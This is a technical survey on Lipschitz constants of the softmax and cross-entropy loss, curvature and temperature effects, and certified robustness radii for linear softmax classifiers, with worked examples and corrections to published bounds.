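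Luo and colleagues give a shorter proof for ℓ2. They bound vᵀJv for a vector v of length 1. As in the convexity proof, this is the variance of the entries of v under the softmax probabilities. By Popoviciu's inequality, a variable confined to an interval of width c has variance at most c²/4. The largest and smallest entries of a unit vector differ by at most √2, so the variance is at most 2/4 = 1/2. J is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so the largest value of vᵀJv is its ℓ2 operator norm, which is therefore at most 1/2. The extreme case is an even split between two classes because that distribution has the largest variance for a given range. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) contains the same proof.

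The softmax map and the loss are thus steepest in different places. With two classes and a wrong class that leads by 5, the gradient of the loss has ℓ2 norm 1.405, close to its maximum, while the norm of J is only 0.013. More generally, *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) shows that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2ε throughout a convex region where the top class has probability at least 1 − ε, which gives 0.02 for a top probability of at least 0.99. An attacker who starts from a confident prediction, right or wrong, can barely move the probabilities with a small change in the scores, even when the loss changes sharply.

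### Numerical checks and competing values

Nair checks the theorem on ten scores, two equal to 0 and eight equal to −20. A step of length 0.0001 in the most sensitive direction changes the probabilities by 0.49999995 times that length. Nair also randomly perturbs the scores inside trained networks and compares the size of the change in the probabilities with the size of the change in the scores. In the attention layers of two language models, the largest ratios were 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B, on prompts from a test of physical common sense. The ratios stayed well below 1/2 for the class scores of the image classifier ResNet-50, on 25,000 images from each of two datasets.

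Such tests can only show that a Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the biggest ratio they find, so the upper bound depends on the proof. However, a single ratio of 0.4999 refutes any smaller constant, including the 1/4 that Nair attributes to Xu and colleagues (2022).

The source of that 1/4 is unclear, but Luo and colleagues derive the same constant for the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which gives the probability of the first of two classes as a function of the score difference t. The ℓ2 constant for the full softmax map is twice as large, 1/2. Moving the two scores in opposite directions by a combined ℓ2 distance of 1 changes t by √2, and the two probabilities then change by equal and opposite amounts, which contributes another factor of √2.

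Far more papers use 1. Nair lists nine that assume it for ℓ2, often citing a proposition by Gao and Pavel (2017). This value is easy to prove because a variance is at most the mean of the squares, and the squared entries of a unit vector are at most 1. Qi and colleagues (2023) used (n − 1)/n for n scores, which is exact for two scores and approaches 1 as n grows.

A Lipschitz constant that is too large gives a guarantee that is true but weaker than necessary, while one that is too small gives a false guarantee. Suppose an attacker can change two equal scores by 0.4 in ℓ2 norm. The incorrect constant 1/4 would limit the change in the probabilities to 0.1. Raising one score by 0.283 and lowering the other by the same amount changes the probabilities by 0.195, which is just within the limit of 0.2 given by the correct constant, 1/2.

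The value 1/2 was known for ℓ2 by 2020. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* states it as a lemma, and the eigenvalue bound in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, from the same year, is equivalent. Yudin and colleagues (2025) derived it again for ℓ2, but as Nair points out, they placed the maximum at a point with zero probabilities, which softmax never reaches. This affects only whether the maximum is attained, since nearby points come arbitrarily close to the same value. Nair extends the result to all ℓr norms and proves that no smaller constant works in any of them.

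### From the softmax constant to the curvature of the loss

The gradient of the loss is p − e_y, and e_y does not change with the scores. The gradient therefore changes exactly as fast as the softmax probabilities, and in ℓ2 the constant 1/2 limits how fast the slope of the loss can change:

‖∇_z ℓ(z + h) − ∇_z ℓ(z)‖₂ ≤ ½‖h‖₂.

Together with convexity, this confines the loss between a tangent plane and a parabola. If g is the gradient at z, then

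ℓ(z) + g · h ≤ ℓ(z + h) ≤ ℓ(z) + g · h + ¼‖h‖₂².

In the three-class example, take all score changes of length up to 0.5. The tangent plane gives a lower bound of 0.269 on the worst loss, and the parabola gives an upper bound of 0.331. The actual worst loss is about 0.300. The Lipschitz constant √2 alone gives an upper bound of 0.877, because this bound uses the steepest possible slope from the start. The parabola keeps steepening while the loss does not, so the Lipschitz bound becomes the lower of the two upper bounds once the score change is longer than about 4.9.

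For other norms, the curvature constant is not 1/2. Nair's theorem uses the same norm for scores and probabilities, but changes in a gradient are measured in the dual of the norm used for the scores. If the scores are measured in ℓ∞, changes in the probabilities are measured in ℓ1. The variance argument still applies. The entries of a vector v with ‖v‖_r ≤ 1 differ by at most 2^(1/q), so by Popoviciu's inequality the variance vᵀJv is at most 2^(2/q)/4. The curvature constant is therefore one quarter of the square of the loss constant.

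| Norm for scores | Loss constant | Softmax constant, same norm for output | Curvature constant of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| ℓ2 | √2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |

*Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) gives the exact curvature at each point when scores are measured in the ℓ∞ norm. This curvature, the ℓ∞-to-ℓ1 norm of J, is 4s(1 − s), where s is the total probability of one group when the classes are split into two groups with probabilities as close to equal as possible. The worst perturbation raises every score in one group and lowers every score in the other by the same amount. In the example, the best split separates class 1 from the other two and gives 0.527. When there are many classes and none has probability above 1/2, finding the best split is a version of the partition problem, so Emadi computes lower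 bounds instead.

This quantity can be close to 1 even when the probabilities are far from uniform. The distribution (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) can be split into two equal halves, so it reaches the maximum. Emadi tracked attention weights, which are also softmax outputs, in three training runs of language models with 774 million parameters. The average largest weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174, yet the median lower bound stayed near 1 in every layer sampled. At least for attention, the worst-case constant describes typical behaviour early in training.

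Bounds on training also combine the loss and curvature constants. Zhang and colleagues use 2β_θ + L_θ² to bound how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the network's parameters, where L_θ and β_θ bound how fast the scores and their gradients change with those parameters. The coefficients 2 and 1 are the loss and curvature constants for ℓ∞. If the scores were measured in ℓ2 instead, √2·β_θ + L_θ²/2 would be enough.

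### The effect of temperature

Many systems divide the scores by a positive number τ, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. By the chain rule, the softmax constant becomes 1/(2τ) and the loss constant becomes 2^(1/q)/τ. The curvature constant comes from a second derivative, so it is divided by τ² and becomes 1/(2τ²) for ℓ2. At τ = 2, the ℓ2 constants for softmax, loss and curvature are 0.25, 0.707 and 0.125. At τ = 0.5, they are 1, 2.828 and 2.

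Nair writes λ for 1/τ and tests the resulting constant λ/2 on CartPole, a simulated balancing task in which a program chooses between two actions. With λ = 4, the predicted constant is 2, and the largest measured ratio was 1.9996.

Raising the temperature does not make the classifier more robust, even though it can make the Lipschitz constants arbitrarily small. Dividing all scores by the same positive number preserves their order, so the predicted class stays the same at every input. In the example, the smallest score change that ties class 2 with class 1 has length 1.414 at every temperature. The safe distance guaranteed by the loss, however, does depend on the temperature. The prediction cannot change while the loss stays below log 2, so dividing the difference between log 2 and the starting loss by the loss's Lipschitz constant gives a safe distance, which is 0.370 at τ = 1. At τ = 2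 the constant halves, but the starting loss rises from 0.170 to 0.464, and the safe distance falls to 0.324. At τ = 0.5 the starting loss is 0.021, but the constant is twice its value at τ = 1, and the safe distance is 0.238.

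## Bounding the loss through the weight matrix

The usual bound on how fast the loss changes with the input is the loss's Lipschitz constant with respect to the scores times the operator norm of W. This bound is quick to compute but often far too large. For a linear classifier, the exact constant is also easy to compute, as the largest distance between the true class's weight vector and any other class's weight vector.

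### Multiplying two constants

If ℓ_r is the norm for the scores and q the dual exponent, the loss constant is 2^(1/q), so a perturbation δ of the input changes the loss by at most

|ℓ(x + δ, y) − ℓ(x, y)| ≤ 2^(1/q) ‖W‖ ‖δ‖.

With ℓ2 for both inputs and scores, the constant is √2 times the spectral norm of W. With ℓ∞ for both, it is twice the largest ℓ1 norm of any row of W. In the three-class example, the spectral norm is 6.24, which gives 8.82 for ℓ2. The row with the largest ℓ1 norm is (3, 4), which gives 14 for ℓ∞.

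The scores are only an intermediate step, so we can measure them in any norm. With ℓ2 for inputs and ℓ∞ for scores, the constant is twice the length of the longest class weight vector. This gives 10 in the example, which is worse than 8.82. For ten nearly identical class vectors of length 1, however, it gives 2, while the spectral norm gives about 4.47.

In the example, the product is too large because its two worst cases lie in different directions. W stretches inputs most along (0.498, 0.867). A step of length 1 in this direction raises the three scores by 4.96, 1.49 and 3.47. The difference between any two scores changes by at most 3.47, so the loss also changes by at most 3.47, although the bound allows 8.82.

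### The exact constant

Since the softmax probabilities add up to one, one can also write the gradient of the loss in x as

g = Σ_j p_j (w_j − w_y).

Let D_y be the largest value of ‖w_j − w_y‖_* over all classes j, where ‖·‖_* is the dual of the norm for inputs. The norm is convex, so the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms:

‖g‖_* ≤ Σ_{j≠y} p_j ‖w_j − w_y‖_* ≤ (1 − p_y) D_y.

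The loss for label y therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most D_y.

No constant smaller than D_y works. Let m be a class whose weight vector is farthest from w_y. By the definition of the dual norm, some direction u of size 1 satisfies u · (w_m − w_y) = D_y. For every other class k, u · (w_k − w_y) is at most D_y, so no class's logit grows faster along u than m's does. As t grows, the softmax probability at x + tu concentrates on m and any classes whose logits grow equally fast. The slope of the loss along u is Σ_j p_j u · (w_j − w_y), which therefore approaches D_y. The offsets b affect only how far the input has to move for the slope to get close to D_y.

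In the example, the class weight vectors differ by (0, 4) for classes 1 and 2, (3, 0) for classes 1 and 3, and (3, −4) for classes 2 and 3. These differences have Euclidean lengths 4, 3 and 5, so the ℓ2 constant is 4 for label 1 and 5 for labels 2 and 3. For label 2, the extreme direction is u = (−0.6, 0.8). The length of the gradient is 2.85 at the origin and rises to 4.73, 4.95 and 4.99 after one, two and three unit steps along u.

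Let D be the largest dual-norm distance between any two class weight vectors. D is a Lipschitz constant of the loss for every label. Computing it takes K(K − 1)/2 distances, or 499,500 for a thousand classes, which is little work for a computer.

In the tightness proof, the input can move as far as necessary, so the true constant can be smaller if inputs have a limited range. If the features in the example cannot be negative, as with pixel values, and b = 0, the score of class 1 is never below the other two, and the steepest slope for label 1 falls from 4 to 2.

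The same constant follows from a general result in convex analysis. Cranko and colleagues use the fact that the Lipschitz constant of a convex Lipschitz function is the largest dual norm in the domain of its convex conjugate, which is essentially the set of slopes the function can have. *Distributionally Robust Multiclass Classification and Applications in Deep Image Classifiers* (2021) works this set out for softmax cross-entropy and obtains the constant as

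sup over γ of ‖Σ_j γ_j w_j − w_y‖_*,

where γ ranges over all probability vectors. A convex function on this set reaches its maximum at a corner, where γ gives probability 1 to a single class, so the supremum is D_y. The paper does not take this last step. It replaces the supremum with 2^(1/q) times the operator norm, which is the composition bound again. Its theorem presents the resulting training problem as an equivalent reformulation of a worst-case problem, but in general it is only an upper bound, and the abstract's word "relax" is more accurate.

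### Slope and curvature near a given input

The factor 1 − p_y makes the bound on the gradient much smaller where the classifier is confidently right. At the example input, the bound is 0.625, while the actual gradient length is 0.474 and the global constant is 4.

This local bound rises as p_y falls, but it is possible to follow it along the whole path of a perturbation. The odds against the true class are (1 − p_y)/p_y, which equals exp(ℓ) − 1. If the loss changes at rate ℓ′ along the path, the logarithm of these odds changes at rate ℓ′/(1 − p_y), which is at most D_y per unit of distance. The odds can therefore grow by a factor of at most exp(D_y‖δ‖), and

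ℓ(x + δ, y) ≤ log(1 + (exp(ℓ(x, y)) − 1) exp(D_y‖δ‖)).

In the example, the odds against class 1 start at 0.185. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.2 can multiply them by at most exp(0.8), about 2.23, so the loss is at most 0.345. The true maximum is 0.302. Using D_1 = 4 only as a Lipschitz constant gives a bound of 0.970, while the earlier bound with a separate distance for each competitor gives 0.331. Replacing those distances with the largest one gives the odds bound, which is slightly looser here but needs only the current loss and one number per label.

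The distances between class weight vectors also limit the curvature. Along a direction v of norm at most 1, the second derivative of the loss is the variance of the numbers w_j · v. These numbers lie in an interval of width at most D, so Popoviciu's inequality limits the curvature to D²/4. In ℓ2, this bound is 6.25 for the example, while multiplying the softmax constant 1/2 by the square of the spectral norm gives a looser bound of 19.4.

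The curvature comes arbitrarily close to D²/4 if the two classes farthest apart can share nearly all the probability. In the example, this happens for classes 2 and 3 far out in the direction (−4, −3). But if four class weight vectors lie at the corners of a unit square and b = 0, the classes at two opposite corners cannot both have larger logits than the other two classes. The curvature then never exceeds 0.25, although D²/4 is 0.5.

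Together with the gradient g, the curvature bound gives

ℓ(x + δ, y) ≤ ℓ(x, y) + g · δ + (D²/8)‖δ‖².

At length 0.2, this bound allows a loss of 0.390, which is worse than the odds bound. It is slightly better for very short perturbations (0.201 against 0.204 at length 0.05) because it starts from the actual gradient.

### A published bound without the factor √2

In a 2018 example on multiclass logistic regression, Cranko and colleagues gave the operator norm of W alone as the bound. Whether this bound holds depends on the norm used for the scores, which they do not name there.

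With two features, two classes and the identity matrix as W, the scores equal the inputs and the spectral norm is 1. The class weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are √2 apart, so the exact ℓ2 constant is √2. For example, if class 1 is the true class and class 2's score is 5 higher, the loss is 5.007. Lowering the first feature by 0.707 and raising the second by the same amount moves the input a distance of 1, widens the lead to 6.414 and raises the loss to 6.416. This increase of 1.409 exceeds the limit of 1 that the spectral norm would give.

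The statement is true if the scores are measured in the ℓ1 norm, because the loss has Lipschitz constant 1 in that norm. The operator norm of the identity matrix is then √2, which matches the exact constant. However, the ℓ1 norm is less convenient for ℓ2 inputs, because the operator norm from ℓ2 to ℓ1 is the largest length of ±w_1 ± w_2 … ± w_K over all choices of signs, and computing it is NP-hard in general. With ten classes there are only 512 cases to check, since reversing every sign leaves the length unchanged, but with a thousand classes there are far too many.

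Later in the same paper, Cranko and colleagues extend their analysis to deep networks and associate the spectral norm with the ℓ2 norm on the inputs, features and outputs. Combining that choice with the logistic regression example gives a constant that can be too small by a factor of up to √2, but no more, because √2 times the spectral norm is always a valid bound. The general formula for deep networks is unaffected, since it includes the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a separate factor.

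The main text of their follow-up paper, *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, contains neither a softmax example nor a correction. Cranko and colleagues write that the Lipschitz constant from the class scores to the loss is "typically at most 1", and they limit only the constant of the scores. For attacks in ℓ2, they also measure the scores in ℓ2. Their experiments use a multiclass hinge loss, which grows with the lead of the highest-scoring wrong class over the correct one. When that wrong class violates the margin, the loss's gradient in the scores has one entry of 1 and one of −1, so its ℓ2 constant is also √2. Their limit of 100 on the scores' constant therefore allows the loss to have a constant of up to 141. This does not affect the accuracies they report under attack, because they obtained those by running the attacks and not from the bound.

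### Removing what the class vectors share

The bound of √2 times the spectral norm of W is exact when the rows of W are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The spectral norm is then 1, so the bound is √2, which is also the distance between every pair of class weight vectors.

At the other extreme, a large component that all rows share can make the bound useless. Adding (100, 0) to every row of the example changes all three scores by the same amount, 100 times the first feature. The probabilities, the loss and the exact constants therefore stay the same, but the composition bound rises from 8.82 to 250.

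Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, instead use this freedom to give all class weight vectors equal length by adding the same vector to each. The classifier then predicts the class whose shifted vector is closest to the features. Such a shift exists whenever the differences between the class weight vectors are linearly independent.

Subtracting the mean row of W from every row, called centring, is the shift that gives the smallest spectral norm. Let P be the matrix that subtracts the average of a score vector's entries from each entry. P is an orthogonal projection, so it never lengthens a vector. If we subtract any vector from every row of W and then multiply by P on the left, we get the centred matrix. This multiplication cannot increase the spectral norm, so no shift gives a smaller norm than centring.

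In the example, the mean row is (2, 2.667), and subtracting it from each row gives (1, 1.333), (1, −2.667) and (−2, 1.333). The spectral norm of the centred matrix is 3.60, so the bound falls from 8.82 to 5.09, close to the exact value of 5. The equal-length shift of Hess and colleagues subtracts (1.5, 2) instead and gives a bound of 5.17.

Centring W also tightens Lipschitz bounds on the probabilities. Hess and colleagues use the spectral norm of W as the bound, reasoning that the softmax constant is below 1. This gives 6.24 in the example. Using the softmax constant of 1/2 and the centred matrix reduces the bound to 1.80.

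If W_c is the centred matrix, its bound satisfies

D ≤ √2 ‖W_c‖₂ ≤ D √(K/2).

The left inequality holds because √2 ‖W_c‖₂ is a valid Lipschitz constant for every label. For the right inequality, the K numbers w_j · v lie in an interval of width at most D for any unit vector v, so their squared deviations from the mean sum to at most KD²/4.

The left inequality is an equality when every pair of class weight vectors is the same distance apart. The right one is an equality when half of the vectors are at one point and half at another. The centred bound could therefore be about 22 times too large for a classifier with a thousand classes in two tight clusters, such as 500 kinds of animal and 500 kinds of vehicle.

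Twice the length of the longest row gives a tighter bound when the shift is chosen well. The best shift subtracts from every row the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the class weight vectors. Jung's theorem limits the radius of that ball in terms of D, the largest distance between the vectors, and implies that the resulting bound is always less than √2 · D. In the example, the centre is (1.5, 2), every shifted row has length 2.5, and the bound is exactly 5.

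How much centring helps a trained classifier depends on the training method. The gradient of the loss with respect to w_j is (p_j − 1)x for the true class and p_j x for every other class, and these gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent on the cross-entropy therefore never changes the mean row, so weights that start at zero stay centred. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately, can introduce a component shared by all rows. A penalty on the spectral norm discourages this shared component, because centring lowers the penalty without changing the loss.

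For a single linear layer, there is little reason to settle for the spectral norm, since D_y requires only K − 1 distances per label. The spectral norm is more useful in networks with several layers, where the bounds for each layer can be multiplied together.

### The matrix norms of Chen and Paschalidis

Other matrix norms give much looser bounds. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Robustified Multivariate Regression and Classification Using Distributionally Robust Optimization*, train multiclass logistic regression with two penalties that limit how fast the loss can change with the input. They present both penalties as relaxations, so they need only be upper bounds.

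The penalty they call MLG-SR combines the sizes of the class weight vectors. For ℓ2 inputs it is

√K ‖W‖_F + Σ_k ‖w_k‖₂,

where the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Their alternative, MLG-1S, replaces ‖W‖_F with a norm that adds up the absolute weights of each feature over all classes and then takes the ℓ2 norm of these totals. In the example the totals are 6 and 8, so this norm is 10, compared with a Frobenius norm of 7.07 and a spectral norm of 6.24.

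The table compares the example's penalties under the composition bound and under the exact constant D. The composition bound here uses the same norm for inputs and scores.

| Bound on the Lipschitz constant | ℓ1 inputs | ℓ2 inputs | ℓ∞ inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLG-SR | 22 | 24.2 | 35 |
| MLG-1S | 19 | 29.3 | 56 |
| Composition | 8 | 8.82 | 14 |
| Composition after centring | 5.33 | 5.09 | 7.33 |
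| Exact constant D | 4 | 5 | 7 |

*Distributionally Robust Learning* (Chen and Paschalidis, 2020) splits the loss into the log-sum-exp of the scores and the score of the true class, then bounds the change in each separately. The penalties lose accuracy at this step because separate bounds ignore the cancellation between the two terms when all scores rise by the same amount.

The factor √K comes from the log-sum-exp term, whose gradient with respect to the scores is the vector of softmax probabilities. Chen and Paschalidis bound each entry by 1, which bounds the vector's length by √K. Since the entries sum to 1, the length is at most 1 and the factor is unnecessary.

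To bound the score of the true class, the derivation sums the norms of all K class weight vectors. But it also assigns infinite cost to changing a label, so the label stays fixed and only the true class's vector matters. The largest single norm would therefore be enough. Using it and dropping the factor √K lowers MLG-SR from 24.2 to 12.1 for ℓ2 inputs.

The excess grows with the number of classes. If W is the identity matrix with K rows, both penalties equal 2K for ℓ2 inputs, while the exact constant is √2 regardless of K. With a thousand classes, the penalties are about 1,400 times the exact constant.

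Part of the excess remains even with two classes. When one class weight vector is zero and the other is β, the matrix norms in Chen and Paschalidis's penalties reduce to the dual norm of β, which is the known, exact penalty for two-class logistic regression. But the coefficients of these norms add up to 1 + √2 for ℓ2 inputs, so the penalties are about 2.41 times the exact one, although Chen and Paschalidis state that the two are equal.

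The norm used for the inputs determines which of the two penalties is smaller. Chen and Paschalidis prove that the matrix norm in MLG-SR is at least as tight as the one in MLG-1S when inputs are measured in an ℓ_r norm with r ≥ 2, and that the reverse holds for ℓ1. The table is consistent with both results. The norm in MLG-1S equals the operator norm of W for ℓ1 inputs, as does the norm in MLG-SR for ℓ∞ inputs, so in those two cases all the excess comes from the other steps.

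A penalty that is too large by a constant factor does less harm in training than in a guarantee. Training multiplies the penalty by a coefficient, and tuning it on validation data, as *Distributionally Robust Multiclass Classification and Applications in Deep Image Classifiers* does, can compensate for the factor. The relative weight that the penalty gives to different entries of W still matters.

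Chen and Paschalidis tested their penalties on simulated data with five features, three classes and 100 training examples, and replaced 20% of the test examples with outliers. Accuracy was 65% for MLG-SR and 66% for MLG-1S, compared with 59% to 67% for four other methods. The smallest ℓ1 change that altered a prediction averaged 0.02 with either penalty and 0.01 with the other methods. Chen and Paschalidis describe this as a 100% improvement, but the standard deviation over the ten runs was 0.03 for MLG-SR and 0.01 for MLG-1S, so the evidence for a gain in robustness is weak.

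## Certified radii for a linear softmax classifier

A margin divided by the fastest rate at which it can shrink is a certified radius. In a linear classifier this rate is the same everywhere, so the radius equals the distance to the decision boundary. Radii computed with one Lipschitz constant for all classes, or from the loss or the probabilities, are often much smaller.

### The exact radius

Let y be the class that the classifier predicts at x. For each competitor j, let m_j = z_y − z_j be the margin and d_j = ‖w_y − w_j‖_* the distance between the two class weight vectors in the dual norm. After a perturbation δ, the margin is

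m_j + (w_y − w_j) · δ ≥ m_j − d_j‖δ‖.

It therefore stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ < m_j/d_j. By the definition of the dual norm, some perturbation of size m_j/d_j reduces the margin to exactly zero. The exact radius is

r = min over j ≠ y of m_j/d_j.

No perturbation smaller than r changes the prediction, and some perturbation of size r produces a tie. The minimum excludes any class with the same weight vector as y, because no perturbation changes the difference between that class's logit and y's.

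In the three-class example, class 2 has margin 2 and distance 4, and class 3 has margin 3 and distance 3. The margin-to-distance ratios are 0.5 and 1, so the radius is 0.5, the smaller of the two. The nearest tie is at (1, 0), where classes 1 and 2 both score 3. Both weight differences lie along an axis, so the radius is the same in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

The class with the second-highest score does not always determine the radius. At the input (0.6, 0.5), the margins are 2 for class 2 and 1.8 for class 3. Class 3 is the runner-up, but class 2's boundary is closer, at a distance of 0.5 compared with 0.6 for class 3.

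The argument comes from work on neural networks, whose score gradients vary with the input. Hein and Andriushchenko write the change in a margin as an integral along the line from x to x + δ. They bound the integral by the largest gradient difference in a ball of radius R and choose the R that gives the best guarantee. In a linear classifier the gradient difference is w_y − w_j everywhere, so the bound does not depend on R, and they note that it is tight in this case.

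The radius can be larger when the inputs have a limited range, as pixel values do. Hein and Andriushchenko also solve this version of the problem. In ℓ2, the smallest perturbation that closes a margin moves each feature in proportion to its entry in w_y − w_j. A feature that reaches the end of its range stays there while the others keep moving. Sorting the features by when they reach their limits gives the solution in roughly d log d steps. Sometimes no permitted input closes the margin. In the example with features between 0 and 1, the other classes can tie with class 1 but never overtake it, however large the perturbation.

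### One constant for all margins

Tsuzuku and colleagues prove a looser certificate that needs only the smallest margin and one Lipschitz constant L for the whole vector of scores. If both inputs and scores are in ℓ2, a perturbation δ moves the scores by at most L‖δ‖. Let a and b be the changes in the two scores that form a margin. Then a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖², so |a| + |b| is at most √2·L‖δ‖, and the margin cannot shrink by more than that. The certified radius is therefore

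min over j of m_j / (√2·L).

Brau and colleagues give the general form, in which 2^(1/q) replaces √2 when inputs and scores are both measured in an ℓ_r norm with dual exponent q. The loss constant contains the same factor for the same reason.

Some papers divide by 2L instead, such as *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018). This factor is correct if L bounds how fast each score changes, because two scores can then each change by L‖δ‖. In the example, L is then 5, the length of the longest class weight vector, and the radius is 0.20.

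For a linear classifier with ℓ2 scores, L is the spectral norm of W. In the example this norm is 6.24, which gives a radius of 2/(√2 × 6.24) = 0.23. Centring W reduces the norm to 3.60 and raises the radius to 0.39. Dividing the margin of 2 by 5, the largest distance between any two class weight vectors, gives 0.40. This is below the exact radius of 0.50 because the largest distance is between classes 2 and 3, while the prediction is class 1. Using only distances from class 1, the largest of which is 4, gives the exact radius here. At (0.6, 0.5), the same method gives 1.8/4 = 0.45, which is below the exact 0.50 because it combines one competitor's margin with the other's distance.

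Tsuzuku and colleagues also prove a version with a separate constant for each competing class. This constant is the distance between the two classes' weight vectors times the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers. With no earlier layers, the Lipschitz constant is 1 and the result is the exact radius.

### Reading a radius from the loss

The prediction cannot change while the loss stays below log 2. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L in the input, it cannot reach log 2 within a distance of

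(log 2 − ℓ(x, y)) / L.

In the example, the certified radius is (0.693 − 0.170)/4 = 0.13. Replacing the exact constant of 4 with the composition bound of 8.82 reduces the radius to 0.06. The true class is unknown at test time, so the calculation uses the loss for the predicted class.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, prove this certificate for any loss with a threshold ℓ₀ below which the classifier is always correct. Zhang, Huang and Xu (2019), in *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, similarly assume that a loss below some small threshold guarantees a correct prediction, which they say generally holds for common losses such as cross-entropy. They propose penalising the integral of the gradient's length over the ball around x. A nonzero integral does not by itself give a certificate, since the loss can still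 cross the threshold in a small part of the ball.

The threshold cannot be higher than log 2. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, correctly remark that the smallest loss at which a classifier errs is at most log K, but log K is not a safe threshold when there are more than two classes. With three classes, suppose the true class is barely ahead of one wrong class and nearly all the probability is split between them. The loss is about 0.69 and the decision boundary is very close, yet a threshold of log 3 would certify a distance of about 0.41/L.

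They also estimate the distance to an error by dividing ℓ₀ − ℓ by the length of the gradient at x, and use the result to compare how vulnerable different images are. The estimate is not a safe radius, because the loss of a linear classifier lies on or above its tangent plane and so can reach the threshold closer to x than the tangent plane does. In the example, the estimate is 0.523/0.474 = 1.10, more than twice the true distance of 0.50.

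Finlay and Oberman correct for this with a second certificate. Let ω(ε) be the most by which the loss can exceed its tangent plane within distance ε. The radius ε is safe if

ℓ(x, y) + ε‖g‖_* + ω(ε) ≤ ℓ₀,

where g is the gradient at x. For a linear softmax classifier, ω(ε) is at most (D²/8)ε², where D is the largest distance between two class weight vectors. This gives a radius of 0.34 in the example.

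In their experiments with deep networks, Finlay and Oberman had to estimate L and ω by sampling, so the resulting distances are not proven bounds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, the Lipschitz version gave an average distance of 0.006 for an ordinary network, while the best attacks needed 0.12. For the network with the strongest gradient penalty, the Lipschitz version gave 0.30 and the best attacks needed 0.81.

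For these figures, Finlay and Oberman used the largest output for a wrong class minus the output for the true class, with a threshold of zero, instead of cross-entropy. If the outputs are scores, this gives the margin certificate with one constant. But they define the outputs as probabilities, which limits how large the certificate can be.

### Why high confidence does not enlarge these radii

The loss is never negative, so the loss certificate is always below log 2/L, which is 0.173 in the example. Multiplying the input by ten, to (10, 5), raises the scores to 50, 30 and 20 and the exact radius to 5, but the loss certificate only rises from 0.13 to 0.17.

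Radii computed from probabilities are similarly limited. In ℓ2, softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2, so the gap p_y − p_j changes by at most ‖W‖₂/√2 per unit of distance. The smallest gap in the example is 0.730, which gives a radius of 0.17, or 0.29 after centring W. Since the gap is always below 1, the radius cannot exceed 0.23 for any input, or 0.39 after centring.

The table shows the effect for two classes whose weight vectors are a distance 1 apart, using the exact constants for the loss and the gap.

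| Margin | Exact radius | From the probability gap | From the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.924 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.523 | 0.566 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.973 | 0.686 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.000 | 0.693 |

Both functions are steep in some places and nearly flat where the classifier is confident. A global Lipschitz constant applies the steepest slope to the whole path, including the long flat part.

The probability gap never does better than the margin with the same matrix norm. For any number of classes,

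p_y − p_j ≤ (p_y − p_j)/(p_y + p_j) = tanh(m_j/2) < m_j/2,

and replacing the gap with m_j/2 turns the gap certificate into the margin certificate. The probabilities do contain all the information needed, because log(p_y/p_j) equals m_j. Anyone who has them to sufficient precision, together with the weights, can compute the exact radius.

The loss certificate is at most half the exact radius. The slope of the loss is at most (1 − p_y)D_y, where p_y is the probability of class y and D_y is the largest distance from w_y to another class weight vector. While the loss is below log 2, p_y is above one half, so the slope is below D_y/2. Every tie has a loss of at least log 2, so the loss must rise from ℓ to log 2 on the way to the nearest tie. Since it rises at a rate below D_y/2, the distance r to that tie is at least 2(log 2 − ℓ)/D_y.

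This argument also doubles the certificate at no cost, from 0.13 to 0.26 in the example. The improved version still has a ceiling, now 2 log 2/D_y. Following the slope all the way removes the ceiling. The odds against class y grow by a factor of at most exp(D_y‖δ‖), and the prediction is safe while they stay below 1, which gives the radius

log(p_y/(1 − p_y)) / D_y.

In the example, this radius is 1.687/4 = 0.42. Like the plain loss certificate, it depends only on the current loss and D_y, but it has no upper limit. At (10, 5), it is 5.00.

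The plain loss certificate depends on the temperature, unlike the exact radius. Changing the temperature is equivalent to rescaling the classifier's output, as *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) notes for two classes. As the temperature approaches zero, so does the certificate, because L grows without limit while the numerator stays below log 2. In the example, the certificate also disappears at temperatures above about 3.6, where the starting loss exceeds log 2.

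Finlay and Oberman use this dependence to explain the failure of some versions of defensive distillation, an early defence that changed the softmax temperature. A high temperature makes the gradients small, but it also raises the loss to the threshold, so small gradients alone are not evidence of robustness.

### A bound on the worst loss that keeps the margins separate

The loss certificate is small because it compresses all the margins into one number before allowing for the perturbation. It is better to apply the perturbation to the margins first and compute the loss afterwards. If ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, each margin falls by at most εd_j, and the loss rises whenever a margin falls. Replacing every margin with its lowest possible value therefore gives the bound that Shen and colleagues obtained from the entropy formula:

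ℓ(x + δ, y) ≤ log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−m_j + εd_j)).

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, use the same step for deep networks. The step works for any loss that depends only on score differences and increases as the wrong classes' scores rise relative to the true class's score. They compute a lower bound on each margin from a linear relaxation of the network. With no hidden layers, this bound for ℓ∞ perturbations reduces to m_j − εd_j, which is exact.

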